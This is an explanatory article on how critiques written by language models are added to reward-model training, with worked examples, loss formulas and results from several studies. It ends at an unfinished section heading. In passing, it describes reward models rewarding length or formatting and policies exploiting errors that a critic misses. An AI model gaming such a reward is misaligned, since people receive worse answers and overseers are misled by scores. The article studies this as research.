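# Synthetic critiques as signals for reward models: instruction following, correctness and style

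## What is a synthetic critique, and what does it tell a reward model?

A synthetic critique is a short assessment of a language model's answer, also written by a language model. It may cover how well the answer follows the instruction, whether its statements are true and how well it reads. Researchers give these critiques to reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They then use the scores to train another language model, the policy, to give answers that people would prefer.

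Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one without explaining why. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) proposed using critiques written by language models to supply the missing reasons.

An invented example shows what is at stake. A prompt asks when and why Paris built the Eiffel Tower, and sets a limit of 50 words. Answer A runs to 80:

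Gustave Eiffel's company, the main contractor, built the Eiffel Tower between January 1887 and March 1889. It was built for the Exposition Universelle, the 1889 world's fair in Paris that marked 100 years since the storming of the Bastille. Maurice Koechlin and Émile Nouguier were the engineers, and Stephen Sauvestre was the architect. The tower opened on 15 May 1889 and was the tallest structure in the world until 1930.

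Answer B takes 36 words:

> Completed in 1899, the Eiffel Tower gave Paris a soaring centrepiece for its great world's fair, the Exposition Universelle. The fair celebrated the French Revolution, and its iron landmark has crowned the city's skyline ever since.

Everything in answer A is true. Answer B reads better and keeps to the limit, but its date is ten years late.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

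A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. The label may come from a person or another model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, comparisons are popular because they are often easier and more reliable than scoring a single answer.

The most common kind of reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how engineers build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer takes the model's internal state at the end of the text and outputs one number, r(x, y), for the prompt x and the answer y. Engineers then train the model and the layer together on preference pairs, using a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

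The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a hidden strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Strengths must be positive, so it is convenient to write each one as eʳ, where the score r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by the first term leaves 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)). This is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two scores. If y⁺ is the answer labelled better and y⁻ the other, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

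loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong. If the scores are equal, the model gives the label a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13. A pair that the model ranks wrongly also changes the model a lot, while one it already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes it.

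The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 3 therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

The reward model then takes the rater's place. In the reinforcement-learning stage that Lambert describes, the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage serves as an anchor. Training maximises, on average,

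r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the policy, π₀ the frozen copy and β the weight of the penalty for drifting away from it. The penalty limits how far the policy moves. It does nothing to correct the reward model, and a reward model that gives points for length will pull the policy towards long answers.

### What a single label leaves out

Suppose the rater picks answer A. The label carries at most one bit of information about two texts that differ in dozens of ways. Answer A has the right year, but it is also longer and plainer and has more names than answer B, and the reward model can lower its loss by using any of these differences to score A higher. More pairs help only if enough of them separate these features, such as pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one.

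When the preference data doesn't separate quality from other attributes, the reward model can learn attributes that predict the labels without tracking quality, as *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes. Length is an obvious candidate, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones. Formatting is another, given the disproportionate preference for lists that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes.

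A hurried rater who does not remember the year could easily choose answer B instead, for its prose. The reward model would then train on a pair in which the preferred answer contains the false date. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

There is some evidence that factual errors lower overall scores only slightly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, fitted a regression to estimate how much each of ten types of error lowered the overall score people gave an answer. Six types had an effect, and refusing to answer had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects.

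Raters can also record how much better the preferred answer is. Some developers have added this to the loss as a margin, m, that the gap between the scores has to exceed: −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m). Meta's Llama 2 used such a term, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements. A margin records how strongly raters prefer an answer, but not why.

One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark the faulty parts of each answer and sort them into three categories: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. They trained a separate reward model on each category. A worker would have marked the sentence containing "1899" in answer B, which gives a reward model far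 more information than a vote for answer A. The workers also agreed with one another more on each category than on which answer was better overall, which the researchers attributed to more concrete definitions. Synthetic critiques are an attempt to get this kind of information without people having to read and mark every answer.

### Critics and their critiques

The critic is the model that writes the critique. It can be a stronger model than the one being trained, or the policy can criticise its own answers. Ye and colleagues asked their critics for one short paragraph on each answer.

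A synthetic critique is an opinion, and different models can produce conflicting critiques of the same answer. When Ye and colleagues had six models assess the same list of uses for a paperclip, Cohere's Command R+ wrote that the suggestions were "creative and practical", while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the list lacked "depth and creativity".

A reward model can use criticism in more than one way. A scalar reward model outputs only a single number. A generative reward model writes an assessment first, then gives a score or chooses the better answer. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt for generative reward models from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs a model to compare two answers on points such as relevance, accuracy and depth, briefly explain its judgment, and then name the winner or declare a tie. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, adds a semi-scalar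 type that outputs both a critique and a number.

Ye and colleagues kept the scalar model and its pairwise loss, but added the critic's text after each answer and trained the model on the two together.

In all these designs, the critique itself may never reach the policy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the language models that act as judges write out their reasoning, but only their scores are used to train the policy. Even a perceptive critique therefore has no effect on the policy unless it changes the score.

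Critics also differ in how many answers they see at once. A critic of single answers reads the prompt and one answer, so it can assess an answer without needing another for comparison. However, it may well miss a fault that a second answer would have exposed. For example, a critic of answer B that also sees answer A has to account for the conflict between their dates.

Comparison has its own weakness, because the order of the answers can affect the result. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested SteamSHP, a reward model that reads two answers together, on human-labelled pairs in both orders. On one dataset it picked the preferred answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% of the time when it came second. The standard precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which takes 56 comparisons for eight answers to one prompt. *Reasoning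 over mathematical objects* includes a scheme that needs only 14, because it picks one answer at random and compares the others only with that one.

### Instruction following, correctness and style

A critique can address several dimensions of an answer's quality. Instruction following is how fully the answer does what the prompt asks, within the prompt's restrictions. Correctness is whether the answer's statements are true or, for code and mathematics, whether the solution works. Style covers clarity, tone, order, layout, and length where the prompt leaves it open.

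When a prompt asks for a word limit, a formal tone or a bulleted list, meeting that request is part of instruction following rather than style. The template that Cui and colleagues wrote for rating instruction following counts "text styles, formats" among the restrictions an answer must respect. On that reading, an 80-word answer to a user who asked for no more than 50 words has a fault of instruction following. Without the limit, the same 80 words would at most be a fault of style.

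Answer B gives a date, as the prompt asked, but the year is wrong. It seems best to count this error only against correctness, because otherwise every false statement would also count against instruction following. An answer that left out the reason for building the tower would be harder to classify. The omission seems to be a failure of instruction following, since the prompt asked for the reason, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which accompanies a dataset of human ratings, groups completeness with correctness. Critics who use different definitions can therefore agree about an answer and still give it different scores on the same dimension.

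The aspects on these lists go back to a 2021 proposal for a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stock phrasing in research papers. They are not based on a theory of good writing. To build UltraFeedback, a large dataset based on similar aims, Cui and colleagues collected about 64,000 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. They then asked GPT-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (admitting uncertainty) and helpfulness, but not on style. GPT-4 saw the four answers together when rating them, and wrote a separate critique of each one.

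Cui and colleagues split quality into aspects to make the rating task less ambiguous, and their results modestly support the idea. A reward model trained with the averaged aspect ratings agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time across four datasets, against 69.9% for one trained with GPT-4's overall scores. The split into aspects may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 gave overall scores one answer at a time but saw four answers side by side when rating aspects, which may have made those ratings steadier.

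The later HelpSteer list is different again: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the last three of which are close to style. Ye and colleagues name instruction following, correctness and style in their abstract, but their prompt for the critics included only helpfulness and correctness. The critiques therefore didn't have to address style, so the results are weak evidence about what style critiques contribute.

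For the two answers about the Eiffel Tower, a critic that covered all three dimensions might write:

| Dimension | Critique of answer A | Critique of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Gives the date and the reason, but runs to 80 words against a limit of 50. Nobody asked for the engineers' names. | Gives a date and a reason in 36 words, within the limit. |
| Correctness | All the statements are true, including the dates of construction. | The year is wrong: workers finished the tower in 1889, not 1899. The reason is right. |
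| Style | Clear but flat, with one plain fact after another. | Fluent and vivid, though the last clause is mostly ornament. |

With these critiques attached, a label in favour of answer A is easier to interpret. A's length is identified as a fault, and the wrong year is the likely reason B lost. The reward model still has to learn from the labels how much extra length a wrong date outweighs. The critiques are also only as good as the critic's knowledge. A critic that mistook 1899 for the correct year would find almost nothing wrong with answer B, and the reward model would receive a critique that favours the false answer.

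## Do reward models improve when they read critiques?

Reward models often improve when they read critiques, but the gain depends on the critic and on how good the reward model already was. The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ye and colleagues, posted in 2024 and published in 2025. Critiques by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo clearly improved reward models that started from language models without preference training. When the starting model had already learned from a lot of preference data, critiques from five of the six critics lowered the reward model's average accuracy.

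### The experiment step by step

The training set held 5,000 preference pairs from conversations with a chatbot. Each critic saw one answer at a time, and a short template introduced its paragraph to the reward model. If c⁺ and c⁻ are the critiques of the preferred and rejected answers, and the colon means "followed by", the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺ : c⁺) − r(x, y⁻ : c⁻) − m)

The baseline had the same loss without the critiques.

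The margin m grew with the strength of the annotator's preference, which could be "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". With a margin of 1, for example, two equal scores would give a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.69, and the preferred answer would have to score one point higher to bring the loss back to 0.69. The margin can't have added much information, because the annotators marked 86.6% of the pairs "slightly better" and only 0.8% "significantly better".

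The Eiffel Tower example suggests why critiques might help. A plain reward model can penalise answer B for its false date only if it has learned the correct one. If the model is also given the critique "The year is wrong", it only needs to learn that people tend to reject answers with such critiques. This pattern is easier to learn and also applies to answers about other subjects.

The reward model still needs the critic after training. In the tests, a reward model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques also received GPT-4 Turbo's critiques of the test answers. Anyone who used it to train a policy would have to run the critic on every answer the policy generated.

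Ye and colleagues built reward models on three language models. Meta's LLaMA-2 7B and Cohere's Command 35B were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Cohere made the third, Command R, by training Command 35B further, partly on preferences. The models that wrote the critiques ranged from the small LLaMA-2 7B Chat to GPT-4 Turbo.

The main test was RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It has four categories:

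- Chat (358 prompts) contains ordinary open-ended requests.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions, with rejected answers that have some superficial appeal.
- Safety (740) checks whether a reward model favours refusals of dangerous requests, and proper answers to harmless ones.
- Reasoning (1,431) contains mathematics, and working code paired with buggy code.

A second test, PandaLM, has 762 prompts, each with labels from three people. Label accuracy, the measure used throughout, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. Random guessing would get about 50%.

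### Results by critic and starting model

This table shows the plain average of the four RewardBench categories, calculated from the published category scores, in per cent.

| Critic | LLaMA-2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
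| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

Eleven of the 12 combinations of critic and base model beat the baseline. The exception was the smallest critic, LLaMA-2 7B Chat, which lowered the LLaMA-2 base model's average by almost 3 points. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped most, with gains of 8.3 and 11.5 points on the two base models, followed by Command R+'s, with about 5 points on each. In an early trial, a small number of human-written critiques led to slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4 Turbo's.

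The paper's text gives larger gains for GPT-4 Turbo, 16 and 14 points, but these figures do not match its table. The average gain across the table's categories, weighted by number of prompts, is about 12 points for each base model. On Command 35B, no category rose by as much as 14 points, so no weighted average could either.

Command R, by contrast, usually did worse with critiques. Its average accuracy was 69.5% without them and between 61.1% and 65.8% with critiques from five of the six critics. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the average by 0.9 points, but that gain disappears if each prompt counts equally, with accuracy at 77.2% against a baseline of 77.8%. On PandaLM, all six critics lowered Command R's accuracy by more than 8 points.

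Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had less to gain because it was already good at modelling preferences. That would explain a small improvement, but not a loss. Perhaps the reward model came to rely on critiques that were less accurate than its own predictions. The drop in Reasoning accuracy from 90.3% to 72.8% with critiques by Command R+ would fit this explanation.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. The researchers report one figure for each combination, without error bars. They also found that reward models built on LLaMA-2 7B were sensitive to training settings, and they tuned the learning rate for the runs with critiques. They do not mention tuning it for the baseline. If they did not, the results may make critiques look somewhat more helpful than they were.

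### Where the gains fall

The next table compares accuracy without critiques and with those of GPT-4 Turbo, again in per cent.

| Test | LLaMA-2 7B base | Command 35B base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 20.1 → 24.5 | 24.9 → 38.3 | 38.6 → 38.0 |
| Chat Hard | 64.3 → 70.0 | 69.3 → 79.6 | 73.9 → 82.5 |
| Safety | 60.0 → 62.7 | 60.0 → 68.8 | 75.1 → 74.1 |
| Reasoning | 54.5 → 75.0 | 71.8 → 85.3 | 90.3 → 87.1 |
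| PandaLM | 25.1 → 42.1 | 36.8 → 50.7 | 63.4 → 51.3 |

On LLaMA-2 7B, the gain in Reasoning is much larger than in any other category. On Command 35B, the gains from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques were much more even, at 9 to 13 points in every category. Chat Hard is the only category in which all three reward models improved.

Based partly on further runs with larger training sets, Ye and colleagues conclude that critiques help most with reasoning and adversarial prompts. In those runs, critiques by Command R+ kept their advantage on Chat Hard at every size. On Reasoning, they led by more than 10 points at first. The paper describes this lead as consistent in one passage, but in another it reports that the two curves meet at 20,000 pairs.

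The researchers suggest that a critique works like a chain of thought, the written reasoning that often helps a language model reach a better answer. A simpler possibility is that the critic adds information the reward model lacks. GPT-4 Turbo may detect a bug that a 7-billion-parameter model would miss, in which case the reward model only has to detect that the critique mentions a bug.

Chat should be the easiest category, yet 20 of the 21 reward models in the experiment did worse than chance on it. LLaMA-2 7B without critiques picked the rejected answer about four times in five. A model that had learned nothing would have scored near 50%, so this one must have learned something that made it prefer the rejected answers. With 10,000 training pairs instead of 5,000, accuracy on Chat reached 91%.

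The main comparison therefore used reward models that had not yet learned to rank ordinary chat. This doesn't explain the gains, because the average without Chat still improves by 9.6 and 10.9 points for the two base models. But the models were very weak for their time. The best reward model in the main experiment averaged 70.4%, while the leading models on the public RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 averaged more than 90%.

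The labels may be part of the problem. A single annotator judged each pair, and the dataset allowed no ties. In one training example, the annotator found one of two poems about the ocean "slightly better", but another annotator could easily have chosen the other. Because so many pairs are this close, the labels contain less reliable information than one would expect from 5,000 comparisons, and a plain reward model has nothing else to learn from.

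### Is one critique worth 40 preference pairs?

Ye and colleagues claim that a good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. Starting from Command 35B, they trained reward models without critiques on up to 200,000 pairs and looked for the point at which these matched a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques.

| Critic for the 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs needed to match | Ratio |
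|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | about 18 |
| Command R | about 62,000 | about 12 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | about 62,000 | about 12 |

The ratio of 40 is 200,000 divided by 5,000. It is a lower bound because the plain reward model had not caught up when the data ran out. Each pair comes with two critiques, one for each answer, so the comparison is between 40 plain pairs and one pair with two critiques. The paper's conclusion describes it this way, but its introduction attributes the whole effect to a single critique.

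Such a ratio also depends on how much the plain pairs help. If accuracy rises slowly as the training set grows, even a small improvement from critiques will match the gain from a very large number of extra pairs. On Chat Hard, more plain pairs made the reward model worse, so some of the 195,000 additional pairs lowered accuracy there and made critiques look more valuable by comparison.

Critiques also don't replace as many extra labelled pairs when the dataset is larger. When the researchers added Command R+ critiques to all 200,000 pairs, the overall result was about the same as without them. A developer who already has that many labels would gain little on average from Command R+ critiques. GPT-4 Turbo critiques might still help, since training on 5,000 pairs with them worked better than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques, but the researchers did not try them on the larger sets.

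A developer also pays for a label only once, but has to run the critic on every answer that the reward model scores. Critiques for 5,000 training pairs require 10,000 short paragraphs, one per answer. A training run in which the policy writes a million answers would require a million more.

### Is the reward model only borrowing the critic's judgement?

If a strong critic can identify the better answer, a reward model could improve simply by learning to imitate the critic's judgments, a form of transfer between models called distillation. Ye and colleagues estimated the limit of this effect by having Command R+ rate each test answer directly from 0 to 10. They counted a pair as correct only if the preferred answer got the higher rating, and treated the resulting accuracy as an upper limit on what a reward model could learn through imitation.

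Command R+ scored 54.6% on Chat and 67.1% on Safety, but only 27.7% on Chat Hard and 6.7% on Reasoning. When it wrote a critique before rating, its scores rose to 36.4% on Chat Hard and 36.9% on Reasoning. Reward models that read critiques did far better in both of these categories. The researchers conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge.

The 6.7% score on Reasoning is misleading, however, because Command R+ often gave both answers the same rating, and the scoring rule counted every tie as a mistake. If all the errors had been ties, and each had earned half a point, as a coin toss would on average, the score would have been 53%. A scale with 11 steps produces many ties, while a scalar reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so the baseline is not a true upper limit.

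In an earlier version of the paper, Ye and colleagues also list the leaderboard scores of Command R+ when it sees both answers and picks one, which allows a fairer comparison. On Reasoning, it scored 70.4% this way, about ten times its score when it rated each answer separately. The reward model built on Command 35B scored 71.8% without critiques and 81.4% with critiques from Command R+. The combination did better than either model alone, which supports the researchers' conclusion more strongly than their own baseline does.

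Some of that 81.4% may come from formatting. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that people wrote most of the preferred answers in RewardBench's mathematics section, while GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones, and the two sets mark the final answer differently. When the researchers gave both sets the same format, a standard reward model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%.

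A later experiment better separates the effect of critiques from that of the critic's preferences. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label pairs of answers and trained two reward models on its labels. One read only the answers and averaged 70.3% on RewardBench. The other also read GPT-4o's critiques, using the method of Ye and colleagues, and averaged 75.4%. Since both learned from GPT-4o's preferences, the 5-point gain must come from the critiques.

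Yet GPT-4o scored 82.4% when it judged the answers itself. The pattern was similar when Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was both labeller and critic. Its critiques raised the reward model's score from 71.8% to 78.0%, but Qwen3-14B scored 83.9% on its own. In both cases the reward model captured only part of the critic's ability to judge answers. Since the reward model needs the critic at scoring time anyway, a developer might do better to use the critic's judgments directly.

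### Do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method with the labels that came with their dataset, and Yu and colleagues re-implemented it on a much larger model. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Re-implementation | Starting model | Labels and critic | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GPT-4o's labels and critiques | 70.3 | 75.4 |
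| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B's labels and critiques | 71.8 | 78.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Dataset labels, GPT-4o's critiques | 73.8 | 82.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Dataset labels, Qwen3-14B's critiques | 73.8 | 79.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Public and synthetic pairs | 86.4 | 87.3 |

Critiques helped in all five comparisons. The small model gained 5 to 8 points and the large one less than 1. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern on Command R, where critiques added less when the reward model was better without them. Neither re-implementation shows the losses that most critics caused on Command R, so those losses may be partly due to the older critics or the noisy training set.

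Chat Hard scores improved in every case, by 9 to 14 points for the small model and 2 points for the large one. This is the most consistent finding across the three studies. Reasoning scores improved less reliably, and with GPT-4o's labels, critiques lowered the score from 81.0% to 79.1%.

Results are more mixed on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, where critiques produced large gains. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge answers independently of their style, and in its hardest pairs the rejected answer is the more attractively presented one. When Zhou and colleagues used the critics' own labels, critiques raised average accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With the dataset's labels, critiques lowered it from 63.1% to 62.4% with GPT-4o as critic and to 61.2% with Qwen3-14B. On the hardest pairs, GPT-4o's critiques lowered accuracy by 3 points, while Qwen3-14B's raised it by 5.

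Zhou and colleagues instead had a strong model explain what was wrong with a rejected answer and then correct the answer with as few changes as possible. In one example, the instruction asks for the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer uses L[0], which returns the first element, and the corrected one uses L[-1]. The two answers are otherwise identical, so a reward model can't learn to prefer the better one for its length or tone.

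Reward models trained with these pairs, numerical ratings and an extra training term that preserved their language ability reached an average accuracy of 79.5% to 84.5% on RewardBench. This was higher than with appended critiques in all four settings, and the trained models did not need a critic.

Results for reward models that write their own critiques are mixed. In *BaseReward*, a study of models that handle images as well as text, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that one such model scored 60.4% on a benchmark where a plain scalar model scored 70.0%. They attributed the gap largely to the quality of the critiques.

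### Which dimension does the work?

We cannot answer this question from Ye and colleagues' results, partly because their prompt left out style. The prompt defines a helpful answer as one that closely answers the user's request, which covers much of instruction following. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a card game for a birthday party, and the rejected answer suggests a scavenger hunt and a limbo competition. The critique is that the answer "didn't directly address the user's request".

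The critiques covered style only when a critic happened to mention it. Command R+, for instance, praised the "positive and straightforward" tone of the list of uses for a paperclip. But style is nearly all there is to judge in the two ocean poems. Both do what the user asked, and correctness hardly applies, so a critique that kept strictly to the prompt would explain little about why one was better.

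The benchmark categories offer some indirect evidence about which kinds of comment help, though none isolates style. Reasoning mostly tests correctness, and much of Chat Hard tests whether the reward model prefers an answer that follows the exact instruction over a more appealing one that doesn't. Critiques helped in both, so comments on correctness and on instruction following probably both contribute. Their effects are hard to separate, though, because each critique covered everything in one paragraph and a remark about a bug could count as either kind of comment.

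To measure how much each dimension contributes, researchers would need to have the critic write a separate comment on each one, train one reward model with all three comments, and train others with one comment left out. They would also need to keep the critiques about the same length, because shorter text alone might lower accuracy. No published study appears to have done this for the method. The re-implementations by Yu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues compare reward models with and without whole critiques.

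It is also unclear how much a policy would benefit. Ye and colleagues did not train one, relying instead on earlier work in which more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. Their tests use a fixed set of answers, but a policy changes its answers in response to the scores. If the critic overlooks a type of error, training could make that error more common, and accuracy on RewardBench would not reveal it.

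## How is a critique turned into a score, and does the score depend on it?

In Ye and colleagues' design, a separate critic must read every answer the reward model scores, and nobody can see how much the critique changed the score. Later designs address one or both of these problems. In some, the reward model writes its own critique before scoring. Others replace the learned score with the critic's stated verdict or a sum of scores for separate dimensions.

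### Writing the critique before the score

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) gave one language model two output layers. The first writes a critique of a single answer. The second, called the reward head, reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and outputs a number. The researchers call this design CLoud, and they train it in three steps:

1. A stronger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes a critique of every answer in the training set. The smaller model learns to imitate these critiques.
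2. The smaller model writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the teacher's.
3. The researchers add the reward head and train the whole model on the new critiques.

If ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻ are the model's own critiques of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss in the third step is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, ĉ⁺) − r(x, y⁻, ĉ⁻)) + λ · (critique loss)

The critique loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the critiques, so this loss preserves the model's ability to write critiques while it learns to score. The weight of this loss is λ.

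The reward head is trained on its own model's critiques, even though the teacher's are presumably better, because it will have only its own model's critiques after training and has to learn how reliable they are. When Ankner and colleagues trained the head on the teacher's critiques instead, accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly at both model sizes.

CLoud had higher average accuracy on RewardBench than plain reward models, by 4.65 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.84 points for Llama-3-70B, with gains in all four categories. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both kinds of model, so the comparison seems fair.

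"Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" also tests whether CLoud helps select better answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then compared the selected answers with answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. CLoud's selections won more often than the plain reward model's, but only by 1.84 percentage points at the smaller model size and 0.89 at the larger. The 405B model had also labelled the training pairs and written the first critiques, so even these small gains may partly reflect its own preferences. Neither the training labels nor this comparison used human judgements.

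A reward model that writes critiques can write several for the same answer and average the scores. In CLoud, averaging added at most 0.70 points on reasoning tasks. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), a study of models that handle images and video, a similar design did worse with averaging because some of the extra critiques were inaccurate.

### Doing without a stronger teacher

CLoud needs critiques from a stronger teacher model, and the developer of the strongest available model has no such teacher. Yu and colleagues therefore had their starting model write its own critiques, used human preference labels to choose among them, and trained that model on the chosen critiques to produce a reward model, Critic-RM.

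They treat the critique as a latent variable, meaning something that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. People prefer one answer for some reason, but the dataset records only the preference. If z⁺ and z⁻ are possible critiques of the two answers, then

p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = Σ p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x, z⁺, z⁻) · p\*(z⁺ | x, y⁺) · p\*(z⁻ | x, y⁻)

Here y⁺ ≻ y⁻ means that y⁺ is preferred, the sum runs over all possible critiques, and p\* is the probability that an ideal critic would write each one.

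Nobody can compute this sum, so Yu and colleagues substitute a trained critic for the ideal one. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, then gives an upper bound on the loss. One part of the bound is the usual preference loss, averaged over the trained critic's critiques. The other measures how far the trained critic is from the ideal. Lowering both parts lowers the bound. (The preprint prints the inequality sign the wrong way round, but the method only needs the correct version.)

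The ideal critic is also unavailable, so the researchers approximate it with a filter. The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes ten critiques of each answer, each ending with a score from 1 to 10. A preference pair stays in the training set only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The model then either merges an answer's critiques into summaries or rates the critiques and keeps the best two.

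Suppose people preferred answer A about the Eiffel Tower, but most of the model's critiques missed the wrong date in answer B and gave B a higher average score. The filter would discard the pair. This removes some mistaken labels, but also cases that the critic gets wrong and could learn from. Because the filter uses only scores, a critique that praised answer A for its length could still pass.

Training gradually shifts from writing critiques to scoring. The loss is λ times the critique loss plus (1 − λ) times the preference loss. During the first pass through the data, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. In the second pass, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. The schedule takes this form because reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same preference pairs more than once, while critique writing benefits from more training. Keeping λ constant or reversing the order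 lowered accuracy.

Yu and colleagues report relative improvements of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and language models acting as judges. On RewardBench, average accuracy was 86.4% for a standard reward model trained on the same pairs, 89.6% for Critic-RM with summarised critiques and 90.5% with ranked ones. The gains over the standard model are 3.2 and 4.1 percentage points, or relative gains of 3.7% and 4.7%.

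In the same experiment, the researchers' re-implementation of CLoud reached 87.6%, only 1.2 points above the standard model and barely better than appended critiques. The gain may be smaller than Ankner and colleagues' because the starting model was stronger or because many of the labels came from people. Critic-RM also did poorly without its filter, especially on Chat Hard, so the choice of critiques seems to matter at least as much as having the reward model write them.

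### Ending in a verdict

A generative reward model usually ends its critique with a verdict, such as "A", so it needs no reward head. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how training usually checks only whether this verdict matches the label. If it does, reinforcement learning makes the whole text more probable. When the label favours answer A, a critique that identifies the wrong date in answer B and ends in "A" therefore gets the same reward as one that reaches "A" by praising answer A for naming the engineers.

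*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 among the models that learned to reason about answers through reinforcement learning. According to Wu, DeepSeek-GRM also writes the principles behind its scoring and can handle several formats. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports that the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM used 1.2 million examples for supervised training and another 237,000 for reinforcement learning.

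A verdict still has to become a number before it can train a policy. One option is to compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer and give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Another is to compare several of the policy's answers with one another and count each answer's wins. A generative reward model that outputs a score instead of a verdict doesn't need this step.

Writing out reasoning does not guarantee better judgement. In a comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.690. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model less than a third of its size, scored 0.693 without writing any reasoning. To save computing, the paper proposes a model that writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* similarly combines quick scoring and slow reasoning in one model.

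Some researchers also reward the critique itself. In *ConsistRM* (2026), the reward model writes several critiques of the same input, and those most similar in meaning to the others earn extra reward. This may make verdicts more stable, but if most of the critiques overlook the date in answer B, the one that catches it won't earn the extra reward.

A judge model's stated verdict may not reflect all the useful information in the model's internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of 50 judge models. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the probes picked the preferred answer 75.6% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the stated verdicts. The probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, and on one set of human preferences they were barely more accurate than the verdicts. Still, the MT-Bench result suggests that the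 verdicts leave out some useful information.

### Adding up scores for separate dimensions

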